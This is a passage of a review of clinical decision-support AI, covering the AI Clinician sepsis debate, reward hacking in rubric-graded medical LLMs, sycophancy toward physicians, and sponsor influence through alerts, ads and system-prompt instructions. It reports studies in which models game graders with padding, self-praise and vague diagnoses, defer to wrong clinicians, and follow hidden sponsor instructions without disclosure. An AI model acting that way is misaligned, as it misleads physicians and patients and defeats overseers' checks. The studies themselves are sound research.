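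A check of *calibration*, meaning whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, would detect the change in the radiotherapy case, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment can't have affected outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. A loss of calibration is harder to interpret, since benefit, harm or a new mix of patients could cause it. If the center responds by retraining the model on the new records, the model will correctly predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumors, but those patients will still go without radiotherapy.

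The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects. The paper doesn't document a hospital where this happened, so how often it happens is unknown. It does note that physicians use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer specifically to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook. Its preferred safeguard is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. It also advises developers to predict outcomes under each treatment.

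### The AI Clinician

*Reinforcement learning* attempts this for a series of decisions. Developers define a score, called the *reward*, and the software looks for the *policy* with the highest expected reward. A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient condition. Such software normally learns by trial and error, but that would be unethical with patients, so medical developers use records of what physicians did.

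The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels).

1. The researchers cut each intensive care record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states with similar measurements.
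2. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which made 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often each action in each state led to each other state.
4. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
5. The software calculated which action in each state had the highest expected reward.

The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians had given. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the physicians, on records from other hospitals, where the reward had to be survival to discharge. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the policy's recommendations.

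Choosing a reward requires weighing harms and benefits, just as choosing a cutoff does. This reward gives the same score to a survivor who needs dialysis for life as to one who recovers fully. The inferred objective is survival, which is a defensible goal, but a patient might also have others.

### Objections and replies

The researchers scored the policy by *weighted importance sampling*, which reuses data from past patients, giving the most weight to those whose physicians happened to do what the policy recommends and almost none to the others. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted that in most of the original paper's 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the physicians. They argued that patients who die despite good treatment lower the physicians'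 score but not the score of a policy that recommends something different for those patients. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* similarly argues that a policy of never treating critical patients would score very well, because physicians almost never do that and the deaths would carry hardly any weight.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, those who needed no drugs. They argued that the AI policy could not be exploiting this because it gives more vasopressor than physicians do. That rules out one way the score could be inflated, but not subtler ones, and they conceded that the method can rank an absurd policy above physicians. They also called such evaluation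 "a very difficult problem" and described the system as nowhere near ready for clinical use.

The method also uses far fewer patients than the size of the database suggests. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write, reports that the evaluation of one sepsis policy on 3,855 patients effectively rested on a few dozen. This can happen even when physicians usually agree with the policy. If they agree on 70% of decisions, independently each time, they agree on all of 14 decisions for only 0.7% of patients, or about 26 out of 3,855. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the approach is most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments.

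Jeter and colleagues also argued that the software could not learn when a patient needs a vasopressor, because its reward ignored blood pressure. In their reconstruction, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements can worsen survival. Their argument is stronger. Gottesman and colleagues warn that rewarding blood pressure alone could lead to harmful overdoses of vasopressor, which would be a case of reward hacking. The reconstruction is also weak evidence about the original software, since it used a different model, one-hour blocks and only patients who had received both treatments.

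The complaint about four-hour blocks is stronger. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a physician gives a vasopressor. The record then shows a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, so the software may learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse".

They argued that the system was safe because they had limited it to treatments physicians gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, but in the other 237, 5% or fewer had.

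### Where this work stood in 2025 and 2026

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still identifies the same core problem: the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons the record doesn't fully capture. If very ill patients get fluid early and often die, early fluid can look harmful.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Their reward combined hospital deaths with blood pressure, blood lactate, a score for organ failure and the norepinephrine dose. In records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while physicians had started it in 31%. Care that matched the rule was associated with 19% lower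 odds of dying in hospital.

This study is more careful than the 2018 one, with hourly blocks and several checks for bias, but the result depends on the developers' choices. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when they weighted the parts of the reward equally or used two-hour blocks. The reward probably favors vasopressin, because the drug raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine whether or not the patient is better off. A factor missing from the records could also explain the whole association if it shifted both the chance of care matching the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45%. How ill a patient looks at the bedside could plausibly do that. The study didn't test the rule on new patients, and critical care director Natalie Achamallah cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced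 in-hospital mortality* that it doesn't show reinforcement learning making these decisions better than clinicians.

Gaps in patient records limit even comparisons of treatment policies on a simulator. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a public simulation built from intensive care records. For 87% of its combinations of patient state and treatment, the records contain too few cases to estimate what happens next. By default, the simulation gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common ones. Choosing treatments at random then produces 78% survival, the same as the physicians' policy. If every rare treatment instead leads to death, survival falls to 1% under random choice and 42% under the physicians' policy. Of the 18 other policies tested, 11 provably beat the physicians' policy if rare treatments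 are assumed to be no better than common ones, but none provably beats it without that assumption.

A good average score can also hide poor advice in the cases where physicians most want help. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a system that ranks 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment by the death rates of similar past patients. Its advice scored higher than the physicians' own decisions when evaluated on 6,928 patients' records using weighted importance sampling. In cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, its estimated advantage was significantly smaller and may have disappeared.

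The researchers then gave complex vignettes to 228 critical care physicians. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel rated optimal in 47.1% of decisions. Always following the system's single recommendation would have been optimal in 31.8%. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3%, though the improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were optimal much more often than those further away. An evaluation based only on past records leaves out these corrections.

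## Language models trained to satisfy a grader

The AI Clinician's developers could take its reward from patient records, which showed whether each patient was alive after 90 days. Records can't establish whether written medical advice is good, so developers of LLMs have a person or another model grade the answers, and train the LLM to write answers that score well. The LLM's inferred objective is then a high grade, which is a stand-in for good advice, much as cost was a stand-in for illness.

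### From human ratings to rubrics

An LLM first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then tune it to answer questions. In one method, people rate or compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters can't easily check every medical fact, so they may prefer an answer that only seems helpful.

Another method uses a *rubric reward*. Each practice question comes with a list of criteria. A criterion has a positive weight if a good answer should meet it and a negative weight if it describes something to avoid. A grader, usually another LLM, decides which criteria hold for a given answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns these decisions into a score:

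R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ|w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the positive criteria, Σ₋ over the negative ones and Σ over all of them. The resulting score lies between 0 and 1. During training, the model writes several answers to the same question and becomes more likely to produce those that score above the group's average, so an answer's score matters only in comparison with the others.

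Suppose a family physician describes a patient with chest pressure and sweating and asks what to do. The weights and both answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to send the patient to an emergency department now | +5 | Yes | No |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions an electrocardiogram | +2 | Yes | Yes |
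| Gives five pieces of general advice, such as stopping smoking | +2 each | None | All five |
| Calls the symptoms harmless | −3 | No | No |
| Reward | | 12/22 = 0.55 | 17/22 = 0.77 |

The long answer scores higher even though it leaves out the emergency referral, so training pushes the model toward answers like it. Doubling the referral's weight to 10 only ties the two answers at 17/27.

### A grader that gives too much credit

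Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak, cheap grader in one run and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger, more expensive one in another. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training. On a sample of medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the stronger one on 92%.

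The researchers looked for *reward hacking*, in which the training score rises while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate in medicine climbed from 39% to 65%. By the end, nearly two thirds of the model's apparent progress was credit no panel member would have given. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Both ranges are probably underestimates, since a credit counted as wrong only if every panel member rejected it. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader in the same way.

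The graders made ordinary mistakes. For example, if a criterion required a drug's dose and its main danger, a grader might give full credit for the dose alone. Graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but never made the required point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

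### A better grader with the same rubric

Even with the strong grader, training made the answers worse when judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare medical answers from before and after training. The panel's models chose the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

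A better grader can't fix this, because it would apply the same lopsided rubric more faithfully. Across some 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking correctness or penalizing unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and unwanted-content criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining the model on a rebalanced rubric.

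### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes most of the problem to grading with a weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the one decision that matters by earning easy points elsewhere, as in the chest pain example.

The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on HealthBench, a public collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Rubric coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the figure developers usually report. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

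The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before first advising a call to 911.

The researchers found the incentive before any training, when they edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

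To remedy this, they sort each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels those points if it applies.

In the chest pain example, one group worth 12 points could contain the referral, the heart attack, the electrocardiogram and the ban on calling the symptoms harmless. The general advice would form a second group worth 10. The short answer would still score 12/22, but the long one would drop to 10/22 because it would earn nothing from the first group.

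The regrouped rubric brought appropriateness up to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points it had lost, so the model ended far below its starting point. The groups' scores are added together, so extra material can still raise the total. Grouping may not be essential, since a grader that read the original checklist and gave one overall score produced an equally good result, at 36.7.

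Answer length could also explain the low appropriateness scores, because training with the weighted sum roughly quadrupled it. When the researchers halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so this test doesn't fully rule out length as the cause. The regrouped rubric provides better evidence, because the model trained on it wrote longer answers than the shortened version, about three times the original length, and still scored almost 10 points higher.

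Two further controls suggest that neither the criteria's weights nor the training data caused the low appropriateness score. Reweighting the criteria left the score at 25.3. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset, without any reward, raised it to 66.3.

Both explanations could be true. Regrouping the criteria without rewording them, which changes only how their scores are added up, recovered 8.9 points. The failure clauses, which fill gaps in the rubric, recovered about 2.3 more, which could be chance variation between training runs. In medicine, how the scores are added up therefore seems to matter more than the gaps, although most of the loss remained after both were fixed.

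### Vague diagnoses, rare diseases and self-praise

Reward hacking also appears when the grader can compare the model's answer with a correct diagnosis. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 959 pathology cases. The model earned a reward if its list of possible diagnoses included the right one, and a larger reward if the list was short and the right diagnosis was near the top.

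The researchers found that models had learned two tricks to satisfy the grader. Because some training cases were unusual, models added rare diseases to every list, including some that were impossible for a patient of that sex. They also gave diagnoses so broad that the grader accepted them as matching many diseases. The researchers added a penalty for both. To catch vagueness, the grader compared each diagnosis with similar but wrong diagnoses from the original case report. A diagnosis that also matched most of those was too vague to be useful.

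In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on HealthBench with a deliberately flawed grader, which gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Rubric training with a sound grader can therefore produce real gains on a benchmark, at least as judged by another AI. A bonus for certain formats did not cause a similar drop, apparently because the model rarely produced those formats and so never learned to exploit the bonus.

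All these experiments used small research models, and in almost all of them AI judges decided what counted as a good answer. Judges can disagree widely. When two of them compared medical answers without a rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one preferred the original model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. The experiments establish a mechanism, but not how often it affects the products physicians use, whose developers may train with better rewards. Developers know about part of the problem, since evaluations of leading models on HealthBench now penalize long answers.

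### Agreeing with the physician

Human raters can reward agreement as well as length. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because an answer seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four tasks and concluded that it probably came from how developers train them.

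In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would comply with requests they had the knowledge to reject. They chose 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly, then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time. When the prompt allowed refusal and reminded the models to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases.

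Those models are now old, and few physicians would make such a request. They are more likely to describe a case and mention the diagnosis they suspect. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model first listed possible diagnoses on its own, then received the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis.

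When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models' lists became an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though copying could explain some of that increase.

A physician's opinion is evidence, so a model should give it some weight. But a model should not give way as readily when the physician is wrong as when the physician is right. To test for this, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for a diagnosis.

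| Model | Initially wrong, switched to the right diagnosis | Initially right, switched to a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

Reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before it answers, made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. A test that counts only how often the model gives in to bad arguments would show only the improvement.

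The models also repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had proposed. Of the steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%. Because a model presents such a step as part of its own analysis, a physician who asks for a second opinion may receive a restatement of the first. Stating beforehand that the clinician was not confident restored GPT-5's lost diagnostic accuracy, but it did not reliably stop the model from repeating the most dangerous steps.

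A model can be more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user claims a senior rank. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) took medical questions that a model had answered correctly and challenged the model three times. GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its correct answers when the user asked it to check again, and 96% when the user posed as the chief of medicine. Across nine models and four kinds of pressure, the share of correct answers that models kept ranged from under 2% to 92%. Medical knowledge did not reliably predict resistance, since GPT-4o had the highest initial accuracy of the nine.

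Newer models still defer to wrong suggestions. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested five models in March 2026, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 dental imaging cases. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% with a neutral question. It fell to between 28.5% and 44.0% when the question added that a specialist had found the case consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. Under this condition, the models' stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers. The researchers left the reasoning modes off, which may have made the models easier to sway.

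Evidence is mixed on whether larger and newer models resist pressure better. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared 20 model configurations on ten patient records and found that larger ones generally resisted better, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency patients who pressed 19 models for care that guidelines advise against. The rate at which models gave in ranged from 0% to 100%, with no consistent link to size or release date. In *The Doctor Will Agree* (2026), Gemini models resisted repeated pushback best, but all ten models changed their answers more readily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases, the opposite of what a physician would want.

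A model can also correct its user without much effect. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians read ten GPT-5 answers that challenged a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the remaining text answered the question as asked.

### The kind of care a model favors

Models can lean toward one kind of care even when no sponsor has paid for the answer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) gave four models a cancer case and a heart case and had them rate their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). When no patient preference was stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. A model that leans toward aggressive care is in effect applying a low treatment threshold that nobody has written down.

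Basu then added statements of preference, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the preference every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu calls this 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but it is 13% to 27% on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Two cases with self-assigned ratings are also too little evidence to establish any model's general leaning.

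Chandak, Alkin and colleagues ran a larger test in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026). They wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go home. Physicians reviewed how each option affected four values: the patient's autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. The researchers then gave the dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 models, putting each dilemma to each model ten times. From the choices, they estimated the percentage weight each model gave to each value, with the four weights totaling 100%.

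Eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These weights are rough. When other physicians reassessed how the options affected the four values, only two models kept the same ranking of all four values, although largely the same models remained furthest from the physicians. The physicians were also volunteers, mostly from US academic centers.

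The finding about consistency doesn't depend on those weights. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet in 82% of the dilemmas, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent where physicians were more divided. Its explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a physician who reads one answer sees a balanced discussion and no sign that the model would almost always recommend the same option.

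## Tools paid for by companies with a stake in the decision

When a company pays for decision support, bias toward its product can be deliberate. The best-documented case did not involve AI.

### An alert designed with an opioid maker

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave physicians its electronic record software for free and earned part of its revenue by building alerts for drug companies. In January 2020 it admitted to taking kickbacks from an opioid company in exchange for using the software to influence prescribing. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create one alert. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The settlement identifies the opioid company only as "Pharma Co. X".

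According to the law firm Covington, the software prompted physicians to assess a patient's pain and, if the score was above a certain level, offered a drop-down menu of options that included "Opioid Therapy". Prosecutors alleged that the two companies added this option regardless of whether the patient's condition called for extended-release opioids, the long-acting kind the sponsor sold.

This alert was rule-based and did not use a model trained on data. Its inferred objective was to increase opioid prescriptions, and in this case documents show that the designers intended that. Testing whether the alert appeared when its rules required it would have found nothing wrong.

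The government also alleged kickbacks in thirteen other alert arrangements. It said that Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria that triggered it and in some cases write its text. A sponsor with that much control can make more patients trigger the alert without making a false statement. If published guidelines disagree about when to treat, for example, it can pick the one with the lowest treatment threshold.

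The $145 million consisted of about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also resolved claims that Practice Fusion had misrepresented its software to get it certified, so the total is a poor measure of the harm the alerts did. The civil claims remain allegations, except for the conduct the company admitted in the criminal case.

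The case also doesn't show how much the alert changed prescribing. The Department of Justice reports that between 2014 and 2019 physicians and other providers wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts. It doesn't report how often the pain alert appeared or compare physicians who saw it with those who didn't. Patients with high pain scores often get opioids anyway. If 120 of 1,000 such visits ended with an opioid prescription, and 110 would have done so without the alert, then the alert caused 10 of the 120 prescriptions. The case does establish that a sponsor could pay to help design advice that physicians had reason to take as clinical, and that both companies expected the alert to raise sales.

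### How a sponsor can reach an LLM's answer

A sponsor can influence a physician who uses an LLM by three routes:

- **Adjacent advertising** appears beside or below the answer. The model does not use it when writing.
- **Sponsor instructions** tell the model to favor certain products. The company that runs the tool usually puts them in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see.
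- **Absorbed promotion** is marketing material in the web pages or articles that a model retrieves to answer a question. It can affect the answer without the tool's owner taking any money or knowing about it.

In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed what the large AI companies had disclosed about their products as of May 2026. The companies that sold advertising mostly described ads placed next to the AI's response. OpenAI, for example, said that ads in ChatGPT appear below the response, are labeled and do not influence the answer. Google could also place ads within its AI search summaries in some markets. Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads.

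Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

Influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the question. do(π) means that a commercial intervention took place, and do(∅) means that none did. To measure influence on a drug recommendation, a tester asks the same question many times with and without the sponsor's material and compares how often the model picks the drug. The influence can be large even when the answers are medically sound in both conditions.

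### Drug advertisements in front of the question

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran that comparison in *Ad-verse Effects*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. According to Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026), the researchers tested 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. They presented the cases either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The ad described the product but didn't ask the model to recommend it. Across 258,559 responses, models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. In four instances, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

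The ad's effect varied widely between developers. According to the French-language summary *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), the ad added more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. It had no net effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6). All were versions available in February 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

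The ads did not clearly increase recommendations when the promoted product was an unsupported supplement or a plainly worse drug. They mostly shifted recommendations among treatments that were all appropriate. This limits the danger to the patient but makes the influence hard to find, because a reviewer who checks each answer against a guideline will pass all of them. The patient may still face a higher bill or receive a slightly less suitable drug.

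The answers gave few clues to the ad's influence. Only 29.9% of the free-text responses that the researchers examined mentioned the ad, with rates from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change.

The researchers put the ad into the model's input, which OpenAI's stated policy is supposed to prevent. The experiment shows what can happen if that policy fails, or if a model retrieves a page that contains similar promotional text. It doesn't show that ads now influence ChatGPT's medical answers.

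### Instructions to favor a sponsor

The main experiments on sponsor instructions, which the Omar study did not use, come from travel booking. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritize certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price.

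Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. When users asked to book an unsponsored flight and the model mentioned a sponsored alternative, it often didn't disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, so a model that resists a sponsor's instruction fairly well may still not tell the user that an option is sponsored.

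Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthy, on average to 64.1% of them compared with 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The study did not test medical decisions, but whatever makes models hold back with poorer travelers might not apply when they advise physicians, who rarely pay for the drugs they prescribe and may not mention what the patient can afford.

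*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. GPT-3.5's rate was close to the original, but GPT-4o's was 45%, compared with about 71% implied by the original results. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI changed the model in the meantime.

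The exact rates also deserve some caution because another model graded the answers. An early version of the replication put the sponsored rate at 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. The grading model had used up its length limit before giving a verdict. Fixing this and two other faults brought the results broadly into line with the original study.

Maier and colleagues then tested a defense that any user could adopt: requesting a neutral comparison table before asking for a recommendation. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models.

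Asking the model for a comparison table may work less well for drugs. In a table of flights, the main difference is price, and the sponsored flight costs $1,200 or more while the alternative costs $700 or less. Two drugs for the same disease can differ in effectiveness, side effects, convenience and price, and the model selects which of these to include and how to describe them. The physician also has to think to ask for the table.

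Both studies also tested a sponsor whose product was likely to hurt the user. The models were instructed to promote payday lenders, who make small loans at very high interest, and a user in financial distress asked for help. In the replication, the open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. In the original study, GPT-5.1 recommended them 71% of the time.

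This is much worse than the result for inferior drugs, where the ads had no clear effect. One likely reason is that the lending models were told to promote the product, while the medical models only saw an ad. Models may also be better at identifying inferior drugs than inferior loans. Until someone runs the medical cases with a sponsor's instruction in the system prompt, it would be unwise to assume that models will avoid recommending an inferior drug when their operator asks them to sell it.

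Wu, Maier and their colleagues used simulated users, but experiments with people suggest that sponsored advice changes choices. In Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants picked a book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a randomly chosen fifth of the catalog was sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled how often participants chose sponsored books.

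A smaller experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisors a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that this raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight times among 233 participants, most of whom still rated the advisor helpful. The decisions included choosing a weight-loss medication, but participants chose for themselves in invented scenarios. Physicians usually know more about the options and might be harder to steer.

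### Promotion in the sources a model reads

A drug company that can't buy a place in an answer can still try to influence the text the model uses. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested this with skincare products and three commercial models. When all products had the same specifications, the models always recommended well-known brands, though a rival could overcome this with a customer rating less than 0.1 stars higher. Marketing language that sounded authoritative, including invented claims of clinical evidence, helped a lesser-known product as much as an extra 0.17 stars.

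When every brand used the same marketing technique, the average gain per brand almost disappeared. Brands that did not use it got no recommendations. In medicine, cheap generic drugs would often be left out, because no single manufacturer gains much from promoting them.

Models seem to prefer familiar drug brands. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes research from Japan, published in Nature Health, in which five leading models strongly favored particular products over others with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what physicians prescribe, and substantially raised spending in a simulation. The finding doesn't prove that marketing was responsible, because a brand that has been on sale for decades also appears more often in trials, guidelines and ordinary medical writing.

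The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health. Neither showed systematic commercial steering, but two studies are too few to rule it out in health tools. The review also cites a study of software development in which seven models consistently preferred certain providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had specified.

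### OpenEvidence and the case for advertising

OpenEvidence, whose rapid spread among clinicians the JAMA study documented, earns revenue from advertising. Its stated policy is to keep advertisements separate from answers.

If the company follows that policy, its ads are of the adjacent kind, which none of the experiments above tested. A physician sees a medical journal ad at some random point in the week, but can see an ad in a question-answering tool while choosing a drug. OpenAI selects ChatGPT ads mainly by their relevance to the conversation. A medical tool that did the same could show a drug maker's ad to a physician who had just described a patient with the relevant disease.

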